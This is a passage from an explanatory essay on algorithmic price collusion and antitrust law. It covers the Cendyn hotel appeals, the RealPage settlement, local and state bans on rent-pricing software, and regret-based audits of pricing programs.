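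The American Antitrust Institute, in *AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panel's Algorithmic Collusion Opinion* (2025), urged the full court to rehear the case and described the software as using the hotels' non-public pricing information. The full court declined that December, according to Law360's *Gibson, et al. v. Cendyn Group, LLC, et al.*, and the Supreme Court refused review on 20 April 2026.

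The Atlantic City guests kept the hub-and-spoke theory, and the Third Circuit revived their suit on 29 July 2026. The table compares what the two groups alleged.

| | Las Vegas | Atlantic City |
|---|---|---|
| Theory on appeal | Separate licences together raised prices | Hotels agreed among themselves to follow the software |
| Private data | Hotels supplied it, but no claim that it shaped rivals' recommendations | Vendor combined it to produce every hotel's recommendations |
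| Recommendations followed | 90%, according to the vendor's marketing | 90%, by the hotels in the suit |
| Changing a recommended rate | Required permission, with no detail on who had it | Only in "need and extreme circumstances", and the vendor scored hotels on how often they did it |
| Hotels adopted the software | 2004 to about 2014 | 2004 to 2018 |
| Result | Dismissal upheld | Dismissal reversed |

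The acceptance rate alone cannot explain the different results, because the 90% figure appears in both cases. It mattered in Atlantic City because the guests combined it with a claim that each hotel knew its rivals were feeding private data into the same program and following its advice. Under those conditions, a hotel can keep its room prices high without much fear that a rival will undercut it. The hotels replied that they could always override the program. The judges answered that competitors fix a price when they agree on it, even if they sometimes depart from it, but added that routine departures might well have defeated the claim.

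The private data mattered more to the judges, who could see honest reasons to use pricing software but few to let competitors benefit from confidential information about current rates and bookings. They borrowed a test from Maureen Ohlhausen, a former acting chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Under that test, if a man named Bob isn't allowed to collect every competitor's confidential pricing plans and then tell each of them what to charge, an algorithm probably isn't either.

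Even whether the complaint alleged pooling was open to interpretation. The trial judge in New Jersey had found no claim that Cendyn "pooled or otherwise commingled" the data. The judge had also wanted more detail on how the algorithm passed information between hotels, which the Third Circuit considered unfair to guests who could not see proprietary code before discovery. The Third Circuit's view helps with the problem that *Twombly* creates for buyers, but they still have to prove at the next stage that an agreement existed.

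The economic evidence is more doubtful than the ruling implies. According to the guests, the hotels together rented 5% fewer rooms in 2022 than in 2019 and charged 25% more for them. Empty rooms are especially costly for a casino hotel because guests also gamble, and in 2019 the city's casinos earned about 55% of their revenue from gambling and 19% from rooms. The judges reasoned that a hotel losing guests would normally cut its rates unless it knew that the others would not, and they could "think of no other explanation". Inflation is another possible explanation, since American consumer prices rose by about 14% over those three years. The hotels may also have watched one another's public prices, and the experiments with pricing programs show that sellers can keep prices up this way. The Ninth Circuit considered the same shift to higher rates and emptier hotels in Las Vegas, and saw nothing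 wrong with a firm trying to maximise its profit.

Lawyers disagree about whether the two rulings conflict. Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026), in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels*, see a possible split between the courts that could bring the issue to the Supreme Court. Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) attributes the difference to the facts alleged, and the law firm Paul, Weiss stresses that the court in the Las Vegas case never ruled on the hub-and-spoke claim. The second view is more convincing on the legal rule, because the Third Circuit relied on an allegation that the Ninth Circuit had already said might matter. The two courts do differ in how suspicious they find a high price.

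Trial courts have also disagreed. Arnold & Porter lists a 2024 ruling that let a price-fixing claim against the software company Yardi proceed and a March 2026 ruling that dismissed a suit against Amadeus, another vendor. But Holland & Knight (2026) finds that claims tend to survive if the plaintiffs allege that competitors pooled confidential data, and to fail without that allegation.

This line is easy to apply, but it may do little for hotel guests. The Atlantic City case has returned to the trial court, according to A&O Shearman's *Third Circuit Reverses Dismissal Of Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Atlantic City Casino-Hotels* (2026). If the guests win, the hotels will owe damages and Cendyn will probably have to keep each client's data apart, but no hotel will have to lower its rates. The hotels will still see one another's advertised rates, and their programs can still react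 to them. Losing the private booking figures might make collusion harder, since a hotel could no longer tell as easily whether a rival was quietly filling its rooms.

### Programs with no hub

Guests who allege collusion can identify a shared vendor as the party that connects the hotels. Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke, two competition law scholars, also describe forms of algorithmic collusion with no such party. *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox* (Sethi, 2026) sets out their scenarios, which can be illustrated with A and B.

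In the Messenger scenario, A and B agree on the high price over lunch and use software to carry out the plan. This is ordinary price fixing despite the software. In Hub-and-Spoke, both hand their pricing to one vendor without speaking to each other, as the casino hotels may have done. In Predictable Agent, each writes its own program with a simple rule, such as matching any price rise and answering any cut with a bigger one. Each seller can see from public prices how the other's program behaves. In Digital Eye, each buys a learning program and gives it profit as its only goal, and the programs learn on their own that high prices are profitable.

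Most of the experiments with Q-learning and language models fit the Digital Eye scenario. Many lawyers assume that section 1 cannot reach it, because no person has agreed to anything or perhaps even knows what the program is doing. Courts have yet to rule on the question. The test about Bob does not help either, since each seller has its own program and none of them collects anyone's secrets.

### Testing the program instead of looking for the lunch

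Sethi argues that section 1 already covers all of these scenarios. On this account, courts tolerate tacit collusion among people for two practical reasons. It is hard to prove, because parallel prices may reflect only a shared change in costs. It is also hard to remedy, as Turner argued, because a court could only set prices or restrict their publication, and either would do more harm than good. Software removes both obstacles, because experts can examine how a program behaves and a judge can order a firm to use a different one. The firm's choice of a collusive program is then the missing element that turns lawful tacit collusion into an unlawful "tacit agreement".

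The answer to Turner is the strongest part of the argument. Unlike a manager, a program can be made to set prices without accounting for rivals' reactions. Q-learning programs barely colluded without a memory of past prices, so a judge could order a firm to remove that memory without having to set a price. But removing rivals' past prices may also deprive the program of useful information about demand. Requiring domination-avoiding programs would be less restrictive, since they can keep their memory, but every seller would have to use one.

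Sethi's answer on proof is less secure. It consists of a separate test for each scenario.

Predictable Agent would have experts read the code and look for rules that reward a rival's high prices and punish its low ones. This should work well for a program that someone wrote line by line, but it is much harder with a language model, whose pricing strategy is not written anywhere as a rule. An expert who read the instructions that led GPT-4 to near-monopoly profits would have found only a generic reminder about profitability.

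For Digital Eye, a court would run the program in a simulated market and see whether it learns to reward and punish. The Q-learning programs would fail this test because they punished price cuts. But the firms in Lee's all-Claude markets kept prices high with little retaliation, so a court looking for punishment might clear them. If the court measured the price level instead, it would be applying an outcome rule and calling the outcome an agreement.

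The result of a simulation also depends on which other programs are in it. Trained Q-learning programs colluded far less when first paired with new programs, so a seller's expert could choose pairings that make the seller's program look harmless. A court could require both sides to test with the programs the competitors used. Discovery makes that possible once a case is under way, but it does not help a shopkeeper decide beforehand which program is safe to install.

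The test for Hub-and-Spoke is whether the average price among a vendor's clients rises as more competitors sign up. A program that coordinates prices should raise them more when it controls more of the market. But the same pattern can appear without coordination. Suppose the software shows hotels that they have been charging too little on busy weekends. The first hotel to adopt it raises its weekend rate. When a competitor does the same, the first hotel loses fewer guests by charging a little more, so it raises its rate again. The average price rises with the number of clients, although every hotel sets its prices independently. Good forecasts can also push prices down. The Third Circuit cites research by Jeanine Miklós-Thal and Catherine Tucker, who found that better forecasts make undercutting more tempting in periods when customers will pay a lot. A court would have to separate these effects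 using data from hotels that chose for themselves when to adopt the software.

Another obstacle is legal. Section 1 requires an agreement between firms, and in Digital Eye each firm has only chosen its own software. The Ninth Circuit held that hotels do not violate section 1 merely by choosing the same software as their competitors, even if they know that the competitors use it. Sethi regards this as formalism, and argues that neither shared intent nor private data is necessary or sufficient for an agreement. This view follows if the only reason to tolerate tacit collusion is the harm done by legal mistakes. But courts also use the agreement test to decide who deserves to pay triple damages, and it is hard to say whether a shop that installed a popular language model in good faith deserves that penalty.

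Without the word "agreement", Sethi's proposal amounts to a design rule against using programs that tend to collude. The rule works well for code written to collude but poorly for general-purpose models, which are the easiest way for a small shop to automate its prices.

### Section 5 and Amazon's Project Nessie

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, another American statute, does not mention agreements. It bans "unfair methods of competition", which could include collusive pricing by a single firm, but the courts have read it more narrowly. In the *Ethyl* case, the FTC acted against makers of a petrol additive who gave customers extra notice of price rises and promised them the best price offered to anyone. The agency argued that these practices made it easier to keep prices high, even though the firms had adopted them separately. Its order was in effect an interaction rule, since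 it restricted the information that helped the firms respond to one another. A federal appeals court cancelled the order in 1984 because, without an agreement, it required evidence of anticompetitive intent or the absence of any legitimate business reason.

The FTC tried again in 2023, when it sued Amazon over a pricing program called Project Nessie. The agency alleged that the program predicted which products other online shops would reprice if Amazon raised its own price, and that Amazon then charged more for those products and kept the higher price when the others followed. The FTC put the extra profit at more than a billion dollars and said that Amazon had stopped using the program in 2019. Amazon says Nessie was meant to keep price matching from driving prices unsustainably low.

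Seller A could do the same with B. Suppose both charge the low price and B's software copies whatever A charged the week before. If A moves to the high price, it earns 2 instead of 6 in the first week. Once B follows, A earns 10 a week, 4 more than at the old price, so it recovers that loss after one more week. B has only matched a competitor's price, which shoppers usually welcome, and has not agreed to anything.

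In September 2024 a federal judge allowed the Nessie claim to go ahead. As Sethi describes the ruling, the judge treated the program as a unilateral practice by Amazon, which the Sherman Act would not cover and which the FTC can challenge under section 5 only by showing anticompetitive intent. The FTC can look for that intent in the decisions of people at Amazon, who built Nessie for a purpose and chose when to switch it on. It alleges that they switched it off during Amazon's big sales events, when the press and customers were paying more attention to prices.

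A learning program could discover the same strategy by trial and error. Its owner might see only that profits had risen, and there would be no plan or memo from which to infer intent. The requirement therefore suits Predictable Agent much better than Digital Eye. Customers could not sue under section 5 in either scenario, because only the FTC can enforce it.

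## Rental software, a settlement and new bans

A legislature can remove the need to prove agreement or intent by banning a kind of software. A landlord who uses a banned program then breaks the law even if they have never spoken to a competitor. American lawmakers have tried this mainly in rental housing, largely because of the Texas company RealPage.

### How RealPage recommended rents

RealPage sells landlords software that recommends a rent for each type of apartment in a building. The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) describes RealPage's AI Revenue Management product. One model predicts how likely a prospective tenant is to apply for an apartment. Two others predict how likely a current tenant is to renew, before and after the landlord approves a renewal offer. The product also estimates how demand responds to price and can show the landlord the lowest and highest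 rents at other buildings. A feature called "auto accept" puts recommendations within set limits into effect without anyone approving them.

Competing landlords supplied RealPage with private data, including the rents in signed leases. Suppose A and B each own a building and advertise apartments at $2,000 a month, but B gives new tenants the first month free. B's real rent over a one-year lease is about $1,833, which A cannot see on B's website. If both landlords send their leases to the same program, it can take B's discount into account when it recommends a rent to A. High prices last only if sellers respond quickly to undercutting, and private data can let them respond within days to discounts they would otherwise miss.

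The Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six large landlords as defendants in January 2025. It alleged under section 1 that the landlords had agreed to share private data through RealPage and to let the software align their rents. It also accused RealPage of monopolisation, alleging that the company's contracts gave it so much data that other vendors could not compete without making similar deals (Justice Department, 2025). According to ProPublica, prosecutors said that one landlord began raising rents within a week of adopting the software and had raised them by more than 25% within 11 months. A RealPage lawyer told ProPublica that the company's use of data had lowered rents and reduced vacancies.

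### What RealPage agreed to change

RealPage settled with the federal government in November 2025, without a trial or an admission. The lawsuit depended on a conduct rule against agreements, but the settlement consists mostly of design rules:

- The software may not use other owners' private data, old or new, when it generates a recommendation. There is a narrow exception for buildings with less than two years of their own data, which may borrow from a building in another metropolitan area if the same owner has nothing comparable.
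- RealPage may train its models on other owners' private data only if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases. Private rents may train only the model that predicts renewals after an offer.
- The models may not identify geographic differences more specific than those between states.
- Any cap on daily rent changes must allow cuts as large as increases. The software may not lower a building's target number of leases, except for rounding, or discourage landlords from overriding it.
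- RealPage may not survey landlords for private data to use in pricing, or host discussions of pricing strategy at its user meetings.
- A court-appointed monitor, paid by RealPage, will check the code and training records for three years. The department can add up to 18 months.

The age limit makes sense because a model can be trained on last year's leases to predict how tenants react to a $50 increase, but those leases don't show that B is offering a free month now. Another clause limits how similar the recommendations can be even when no private data is involved. RealPage sometimes uses an artificial demand curve built without such data, and it may no longer use the same curve for competing owners' buildings in one metropolitan area.

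But RealPage can still use public data, which the settlement defines broadly to include advertised rents, discounts and vacancies, as well as anything a leasing office tells a person who plausibly presents himself as a prospective renter. The software can therefore still respond to every competitor's advertised rent. For five years the department can ask the court for more relief if the settlement fails to "fully redress the violations alleged", but high rents alone would not prove that it had failed. The settlement does not require any landlord to charge less, and one critic quoted in Common Dreams' *'Terrible for Renters'* (2025) called it "a green light to algorithmic price-fixing". That is too harsh, because landlords can offer secret discounts more easily once RealPage loses current private data.

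A court must find that such a settlement is in the public interest before it becomes final. The government has answered the public comments. A July 2026 filing about another defendant, the property manager Willow Bridge, refers to the RealPage judgment as "entered" (Justice Department, 2026), but that wording may only anticipate the court's approval. Most of RealPage's deadlines run from an interim order rather than the final judgment.

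In September 2026, a group of states urged the court to reject RealPage's argument that the federal deal had made the states' claims moot, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. Separately, a federal court has approved the settlement of the renters' lawsuit, according to Strupp (2026), *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*.

### Three bans and their wording

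San Francisco, New York and California have each passed a rule on pricing software. The texts of the three rules differ considerably, though news reports often describe them all as bans on algorithmic price fixing.

| | San Francisco | New York | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took effect | October 2024 | December 2025 | January 2026 |
| Market | Rental housing | Rental housing | All goods and services |
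| Forbidden act | Selling the software to landlords, or using it to set rents or occupancy | For landlords, setting lease terms on its recommendations; for vendors, helping landlords agree not to compete | Using or distributing it as part of an agreement in restraint of trade, or coercing someone to adopt its price |
| Software covered | Makes calculations with competitors' private data to advise on rents or vacancies | Collects prices, supply levels or lease dates from two or more owners or managers, processes them and recommends lease terms | Any method used by two or more persons that uses competitor data to influence a price or commercial term |
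| Public data | Do not count | Not excluded | Count |
| State of mind | None required | Knowledge or reckless disregard | None stated |
| Penalties | Up to $1,000 per apartment per month, plus damages | Those of state antitrust law, including triple damages | Triple damages, and criminal fines of up to $6 million for companies |

San Francisco's ban is the clearest design rule. *Sec. 37.10C Use and Sale of Algorithmic Devices Prohibited* lets the city attorney, tenants and tenants' rights groups sue without proving an agreement, intent or higher rents. A landlord who used the software for 200 apartments for a year would face up to $2.4 million in penalties. The ordinance has no exception for old data, so a model trained on year-old private rent data may be illegal in San Francisco even though the federal settlement allows it.

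The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Ban on Automated Rent-Setting* (2024) expressly allows rent software that uses public data, and it does not regulate the amount of rent. RealPage responded by removing competitors' private data from the recommendations it still sells to San Francisco landlords, according to Multifamily Dive.

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) still prohibits an "agreement" but extends the word to cover knowingly or recklessly setting rents on the software's recommendations, even if the landlord has no contact with another landlord. The legislature has in effect adopted Sethi's argument that choosing the program can be enough, though only for housing. The statute does not cover a program that uses only one landlord's own records, so it is narrower than Foley & Lardner's *How Companies Can Roll With NY's New Algorithmic Pricing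 Rules* (2025) suggests in describing it as the first state law to bar the use of algorithms to set rents.

A federal judge blocked the landlord provision on 29 September 2026, after RealPage argued that it violated the right to free speech. Devlin (2026) explains in *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test* that the judge, who called the decision a "close call", treated a recommended rent as commercial speech, which the state may restrict only if the law reasonably fits its purpose. The ruling is preliminary, and Law360's *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law* reports that RealPage has urged the court not to reconsider it. Devlin expects the reasoning to affect laws on personalised pricing, such as New York's One Fair Price Act, though those laws concern how one seller uses data about its customers rather than how sellers respond to each other.

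An early draft of California's bill set a design rule, banning any pricing algorithm that used, or was trained on, competitors' nonpublic data. The enacted text, the California Legislature's *AB-325 Cartwright Act* (2025), is closer to ordinary antitrust law. It covers public data and every industry, but applies only where there is an agreement or coercion. *California Legislature Passes AB 325* (2025), a press release from the office of the bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Aguiar-Curry, wrongly says that liability applies only when a business is forced to follow the algorithm. Two firms that willingly agree to use one also break the law.

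California also made it easier to start a case. A complaint must still make an agreement plausible, but it no longer has to include facts that tend to exclude independent action, so more plaintiffs could reach discovery. A separate law raised the maximum criminal fine per violation from $1 million to $6 million for companies and from $250,000 to $1 million for individuals, according to Crowell & Moring's *California Increases Antitrust Penalties* (2025).

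### Does the software raise rents?

The 25% rise in the landlord's rents is weak evidence without figures for similar buildings nearby. The most useful study is *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (2024), by the economists Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim. They worked out which property managers had adopted pricing software and matched this with data on American apartment buildings from 2005 to 2019.

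Buildings that used the software raised rents more in booms and lowered them more in downturns than other buildings in the same market. Better forecasting would have this effect, and lower rents help people who need an apartment in a recession. But where more landlords used the software, rents were higher, even in buildings that didn't use it.

To separate forecasting from coordination, Calder-Wang and Kim estimated tenants' demand and then tested whether the rents were better explained by each landlord maximising its own profit or by landlords with the same software maximising their joint profit. The joint-profit explanation fitted the data better and implied that coordination added about $25 a month to the average rent in affected buildings. In December 2024 the White House Council of Economic Advisers published a higher estimate of about $70 a month for each apartment priced with an algorithm.

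Both numbers depend on a model of what landlords would have charged otherwise. They also don't separate the increase caused by private data from the increase caused by many landlords using the same program. In San Francisco, a ban on private data might therefore save tenants most of the $25 or very little of it.

Citywide rents since the ban cannot show whether it lowered rents, because a boom in AI jobs pushed them up at the same time. Researchers could compare buildings that had used private data with buildings that never did, before and after October 2024. This comparison would probably understate the ban's benefit, because the software may also have raised rents in buildings without it, in which case a successful ban would lower rents in both groups.

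### Overbreadth and lost efficiency

The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies argued that shops, banks and airlines use pricing algorithms to save money and respond faster to supply and demand, and that existing law covers collusion by computer. The California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), an analysis prepared before the final vote, records their complaint that the bill would apply to practically any computation and leave firms unsure which competitor data they could use.

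The complaint about data was valid for the early draft, but it quotes language the legislature had already removed. According to the analysis, firms that develop or use their own pricing tools are unaffected. It remains unclear what counts as coercion, because the statute does not define it. If a vendor locks a shop out for refusing a price, that is probably coercion, but merely making refusal tedious may not be.

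New York's law is more open to the criticism that it is too broad, because it does not exclude public data and requires no coercion or contact between landlords. It could discourage a small landlord from using a program that only averages advertised rents in the neighbourhood. According to Multifamily Dive, the state attorney general replied in court that pricing algorithms can let landlords charge much more than a competitive market would allow. Calder-Wang and Kim's results support both sides, since a ban could end both the extra $25 in rent and the lower rents in downturns. San Francisco's ban sacrifices less efficiency, because landlords keep their forecasting software and lose only their competitors' private data.

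### Programs that the bans miss

The table below shows whether each rule would apply if landlords A and B, who have never communicated, set rents with each arrangement. It does not take into account the injunction in New York.

| Arrangement | San Francisco | New York | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vendor pools their private data | Yes | Yes | Only with an agreement or coercion |
| One vendor uses only advertised rents | No | Probably | Only with an agreement or coercion |
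| Each has its own Q-learning program that sees the other's advertised rent | No | Perhaps | No |
| Each gives advertised rents to the same language model | No | Perhaps | Only with an agreement or coercion |
| B's program picks rents at random and ignores A | No | No | No |

New York's law comes closest to covering separate learning agents. If owners A and B use separate programs, A's program takes in and processes rents from both. However, the statute applies only if the program also recommends lease terms to a landlord. The programs in the experiments set prices themselves, so a lawyer could argue that they recommend nothing. It is also unclear whether a program that reads B's public listing collects data "from" B. Even if a court decided that the law covers these programs, the state cannot currently enforce this part of it against landlords.

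The last row is the earlier example of high prices without threats. A rule about competitor data cannot cover B's program, because the program uses no such data.

San Francisco's distinction between public and private data would have made no difference in the main pricing experiments, because all the sellers could see each other's past prices. A stricter design rule could ban software from using competitors' prices, even public ones, but that would also stop a landlord from using the software to match a rent cut at the building next door.

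### Harrington's proposal

Joseph Harrington, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, proposed a different design rule in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2018). The rule would make it illegal in itself to use a pricing program that responds to competitors in ways that support collusion, wherever its data come from. Like Sethi, Harrington relies on experts to examine the program, by reading its code or feeding it invented prices to see how it reacts.

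Deciding which reactions to ban is harder. Harrington suggests letting learning programs compete in simulated markets until some settle on high prices and others on competitive ones. Researchers would look for features common in the high-price programs and rare in the competitive ones. They would then rerun the markets without programs that have those features, to check that prices fall and that the ban does not make pricing much less efficient.

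Matching a competitor's price cut would be a poor candidate for a ban, since vigorous competitors do that too. Responding to a competitor's small price cut by going even lower, as the Q-learning programs did, might be a better one.

Harrington's rule would cover separate programs that use only public prices, which most current bans do not. But like Sethi's test for learning programs, it could miss firms that keep prices high without much retaliation. It would also require repeated tests, because a learning program that passes once may later learn to punish competitors. A language model's behavior also depends on the owner's instructions, so testing the model alone would not show what it does in a particular shop.

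## Auditing a seller's price record

A pricing program that passes a laboratory test may behave differently in the market. Volkswagen's diesel cars met emissions limits in official tests but exceeded them on the road, and a software vendor could build a pricing program that cheats in the same way. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose auditing what the program did in the market instead, using the seller's own log of prices and sales. Every seller that uses pricing software would have to keep passing this audit, regardless of how the program works or what the seller intended.

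### Regret at a high price

The audit measures calibrated regret, which is how much more a seller would have earned by replacing each price it used with a better one if the other sellers had behaved the same way. When A and B both charge the high price, each earns 10 a week. A could have earned 14 by charging the low price, so its regret is 4. When both charge the low price, A would have earned less by switching, so its regret is zero.

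A's regret is 4 even if keeping its price high is its most profitable plan. At *d* = 0.9 that plan is profitable because B would retaliate against a price cut, but calibrated regret does not count later retaliation. The audit therefore amounts to an order to ignore how rivals will react. Turner thought managers could not sensibly obey such an order, but standard learning programs can. In 1988 Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, doubted that courts could enforce one.

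For a seller with cost *c* over *T* rounds, the formula is

*R*(*c*) = max over σ of (1/*T*) × Σₜ [(σ(*p*ₜ) − *c*) × *x*ₜ(σ(*p*ₜ)) − (*p*ₜ − *c*) × *x*ₜ(*p*ₜ)]

Here *p*ₜ is the price in round *t*, and *x*ₜ(*p*) is the quantity the seller would have sold at price *p* in that round. The symbol σ is a replacement rule, such as "charge 1.60 whenever you charged 2.05". A rule can change some prices and leave others unchanged, and the formula uses the most profitable rule.

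In the four-seller market from the language model experiments, a unit costs 1 and a cartel would charge 2.05. If all four sellers charge 2.05, each sells to 19% of buyers and earns 0.20 a round. If one seller had charged 1.60 instead, it would have sold to 59% and earned 0.35, so its regret is about 0.15. If all four charge the competitive price of 1.33, none of them would have earned more by charging a different price, so regret is zero.

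Regret also detects high prices that a profit index misses. If all four sellers charge 3.00, each earns 0.034, but any one of them would have earned about 0.54 by charging 1.79 while the others stayed at 3.00. Each seller's regret is therefore 0.51, more than three times the regret at the cartel price. The auditor can calculate this without knowing whether threats, bad software or ignorance kept the price up.

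A seller can also have regret because its price is too low. A shop that charges 1.10 while its three rivals charge 1.33 earns 0.045 a round instead of 0.081. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, reply that a profit-seeking seller has no good reason to use a program that prices badly. This is unconvincing for a new shop that wants people to try it. A regulator could instead count only replacements that lower the price, which would clear the low-priced shop while still catching a cartel.

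### From a log to a verdict

The audit has five steps.

1. In each round the seller logs the price it charged, the quantity it sold, and the probability with which its program would have charged each possible price.
2. The auditor estimates how much the seller would have sold at the prices it did not charge in that round.
3. For each price in the log, the auditor finds the most profitable replacement, and then adds up the gains.
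4. The auditor repeats this for every cost the regulator considers plausible and keeps the lowest regret.
5. The auditor adds a margin for statistical error. The seller passes if the total is no more than twice a target that the regulator has set.

The second step is the hard one because nobody can see what would have happened at another price. The auditor can estimate it from the program's own experiments. Suppose the program charges 2.05 with probability 95% and 1.60 with probability 5%. Over 1,000 rounds it charges 1.60 about 50 times and sells to 59% of buyers each time. The auditor multiplies those sales by 20 (one divided by 5%) and counts zero for all other rounds. The average over 1,000 rounds is 50 × 20 × 0.59 / 1,000, or 0.59, the correct share of buyers at 1.60. This still works on average if the program changes its probabilities as it learns.

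The auditor needs no source code and no data from rivals. A seller could use cryptography to show that it drew its prices according to the probabilities in the log.

The 2024 version required the program to have some chance of choosing every possible price in every round. Any program could comply by occasionally picking a price at random, but a shop that prefers to charge 2.99 may not want to charge 3.00. The 2025 version drops this requirement. The auditor instead pessimistically assumes that, at an untried price, the seller would have sold as much as at the nearest lower price it did try, or to every buyer if it tried no lower price. Hartline and colleagues prove that, however much data an audit has, it must be at least this strict to avoid understating regret.

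This puts the burden of proof on the seller. If a seller always charges the competitive price of 1.33, its log contains no evidence about 1.32, so the auditor has to assume that every buyer would have bought at that price. Under that assumption, the seller would have earned 0.32 instead of 0.08 by charging 1.32, so it fails the audit despite competing perfectly. It has to experiment with other prices to pass.

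With enough data, a seller will very probably pass if its regret at its true cost is within the target even on the pessimistic assumption. It will very probably fail if its regret is at least twice the target at every plausible cost. If the regulator knows that a unit costs 1 and sets the target at 0.05, a member of the four-seller cartel fails because its regret of 0.15 is three times the target.

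### A high price and a convenient cost

A price of 2.05 is perfectly competitive for a seller with high enough costs. In this market a seller's best response satisfies

price − cost = 0.25 / (1 − market share)

At a price of 2.05 and a market share of 0.192, the right-hand side is 0.31, so a seller with a cost of 1.74 would have no regret. Because the auditor uses the plausible cost that gives the lowest regret, the verdict depends on the highest cost the regulator considers plausible. The table assumes a target of 0.05 and enough data to make the error margin negligible.

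| Highest plausible cost | Lowest regret at a price of 2.05 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 (the true cost) | 0.152 | Fail |
| 1.10 | 0.115 | Fail |
| 1.25 | 0.068 | Pass |
| 1.50 | 0.016 | Pass |
| 1.74 | 0 | Pass |

A regulator that overestimates the highest plausible cost by 25% would thus clear a seller charging the full cartel price.

A seller can charge more than the competitive price and still pass the audit without lying about its cost. Hartline and colleagues simulated two sellers with costs of 0.1 and 0.2 that used a simple form of Q-learning with no memory of past prices. Each program used its seller's true cost. In most of the 100 runs, the sellers settled at prices of 0.60 and 0.65, although the most profitable competitive prices were 0.50 and 0.55. The seller with a cost of 0.1 had an estimated regret of about 0.012 at that cost, but only 0.003 if the auditor allowed for a cost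 of 0.3. With a cut-off of 0.006, it would pass only if the auditor allowed for the higher cost.

The authors propose investigating costs in each industry. They also suggest that outside vendors' software log the cost each client enters, which would help in cases like this simulation but not if a client enters a false cost. Invoices can show what a shop pays for a tin of paint, but the cost of letting a hotel room is harder to establish, because selling the room today may mean giving up a higher price next week. The audit also assumes that a seller's cost stays the same throughout the log, but costs rarely stay the same for long.

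### Twelve years of prices

The 2025 paper proves that the audit is reliable once the number of rounds reaches

*T* = 2 × ln(2*k*²/α) × (*k* × *P*/*r*)² × (1/π + 1)²

where *k* is the number of possible prices, *P* the highest of them, *r* the target, α the accepted chance of error and π the smallest probability with which the program uses any price it uses at all.

Suppose a seller has only five prices, none above 2.50, and uses each at least 5% of the time. For a target of 0.05 and a 5% chance of error, the formula gives about 380 million rounds, or 12 years at one price a second. With 15 prices, each used at least 1% of the time, it gives about 100 billion rounds, or more than 3,000 years.

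These are worst-case guarantees, and a real audit might need far less data. Hartline and colleagues accept that the requirement is large and recommend the method for online markets with very frequent sales. But the error margin in the pass rule comes from the same worst-case mathematics. Their simulation ran for a million rounds, and its programs experimented 1% of the time across 19 prices. At a 5% chance of error, the formula gives a margin of about 150, in a market where no price exceeds 0.95. They compared estimated regret with the cut-off without adding the margin. If they had added it, no seller could have passed. The audit can't work as a legal test until someone finds a much tighter margin.

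Many shops also have no record of the probabilities behind their prices. If a pricing program changes slowly, the auditor can estimate these probabilities from how often it charged each price over a period such as a day. Nobody yet has a test that shows from the data whether a program changes slowly enough for this estimate to be reliable.

### A program that tosses a coin

Hartline and colleagues call their definition of non-collusion consequentialist because it judges a seller by what its program did, not by what kind of program it is. They imagine a program that secretly tosses a coin before the first round, then colludes forever on heads or competes forever on tails. The seller passes the audit if the coin lands on tails, even if the auditor has evidence of the toss.

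They also prove that an auditor who has only the price record cannot do better. Suppose the program's regret is 0.152 on heads and zero on tails, for an average of 0.076. The log will show either 0.152 or zero, and more data will not help because the program tosses the coin only once. If the coin lands tails, the log is identical to an honest program's. The auditor's formula must then give the same result for both programs, so it cannot match both the honest program's regret of zero and the coin-tosser's average of 0.076.

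The proof does not protect a seller from other evidence. Source code or an engineer's email could reveal the coin, and a conduct rule could then punish the seller for using such a program. The audit is an outcome rule. Hartline and colleagues also describe it as a per se rule, the antitrust term for a ban that courts enforce without weighing harm against benefit. The two descriptions are compatible because "outcome" refers to what triggers the rule, while "per se" refers to which excuses a court will hear.

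### Sellers that beat a weaker test

A simpler audit would check whether the seller could have earned more by charging one fixed price throughout. Programs that do well by this standard are common, but ways to game the standard are also common.

In an example from the 2024 paper, two sellers with costs of 0.1 and 0.2 face buyers who value each product between 0 and 1. The low-cost seller can tell when a buyer values both products at 0.5 or less. It charges those buyers 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, the same price as its rival. It passes the simpler audit because it earns about 0.178 per buyer, more than the roughly 0.177 it would have earned with the best single price. It fails the audit based on calibrated regret because it would have earned about 0.013 more by replacing 0.66 with 0.60 and keeping the 0.30.

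The same feature protects sellers that use information honestly. Hotels in a business district all charge more on weekdays because they know demand is higher then. Their prices move together, but each hotel passes the audit if its weekday price is a best response on weekdays and its weekend price is a best response at weekends.

Sellers can beat the simpler audit even without private information. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* explains that many programs keep a running total of what each price would have earned and favour the price with the highest total. A rival can build up one price's total over a long period and then change its own behaviour, and the program will keep charging that price until another price's total overtakes it. The 2025 paper constructs a market with stable demand in which this tactic keeps both sellers' prices too high for a constant fraction of the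 rounds. Both sellers earn more than they could in any competitive equilibrium, and both would pass the simpler audit.

Even a test of calibrated regret protects buyers only if every seller passes it. In the earlier example of high prices without threats, B charges 0.45 or 1.00 at random and A learns to charge 0.99. A's regret is zero, because undercutting 0.45 would earn it less, but buyers still overpay. B earns 0.225 a round and could have earned 0.98 by always charging 0.98, so its regret is about 0.76 and it fails the test. The audit has to cover B, even though only A uses a learning program. If B is a shopkeeper who sets prices by tossing a coin, a rule that applies only to pricing software would miss the cause of the high price.

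Arunachaleswaran and colleagues suggest that such cases may require a new idea of what counts as collusion. *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'* (2026) objects that collusion takes at least two, and here only one seller fails to compete. The argument matters a great deal under current law. In Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025), the economist Mallesh Pai says that regulators find it very hard to object to a price if they cannot point to a threat or an agreement. But B fails the audit whether or not the case counts as collusion.

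### Acting before the price is set

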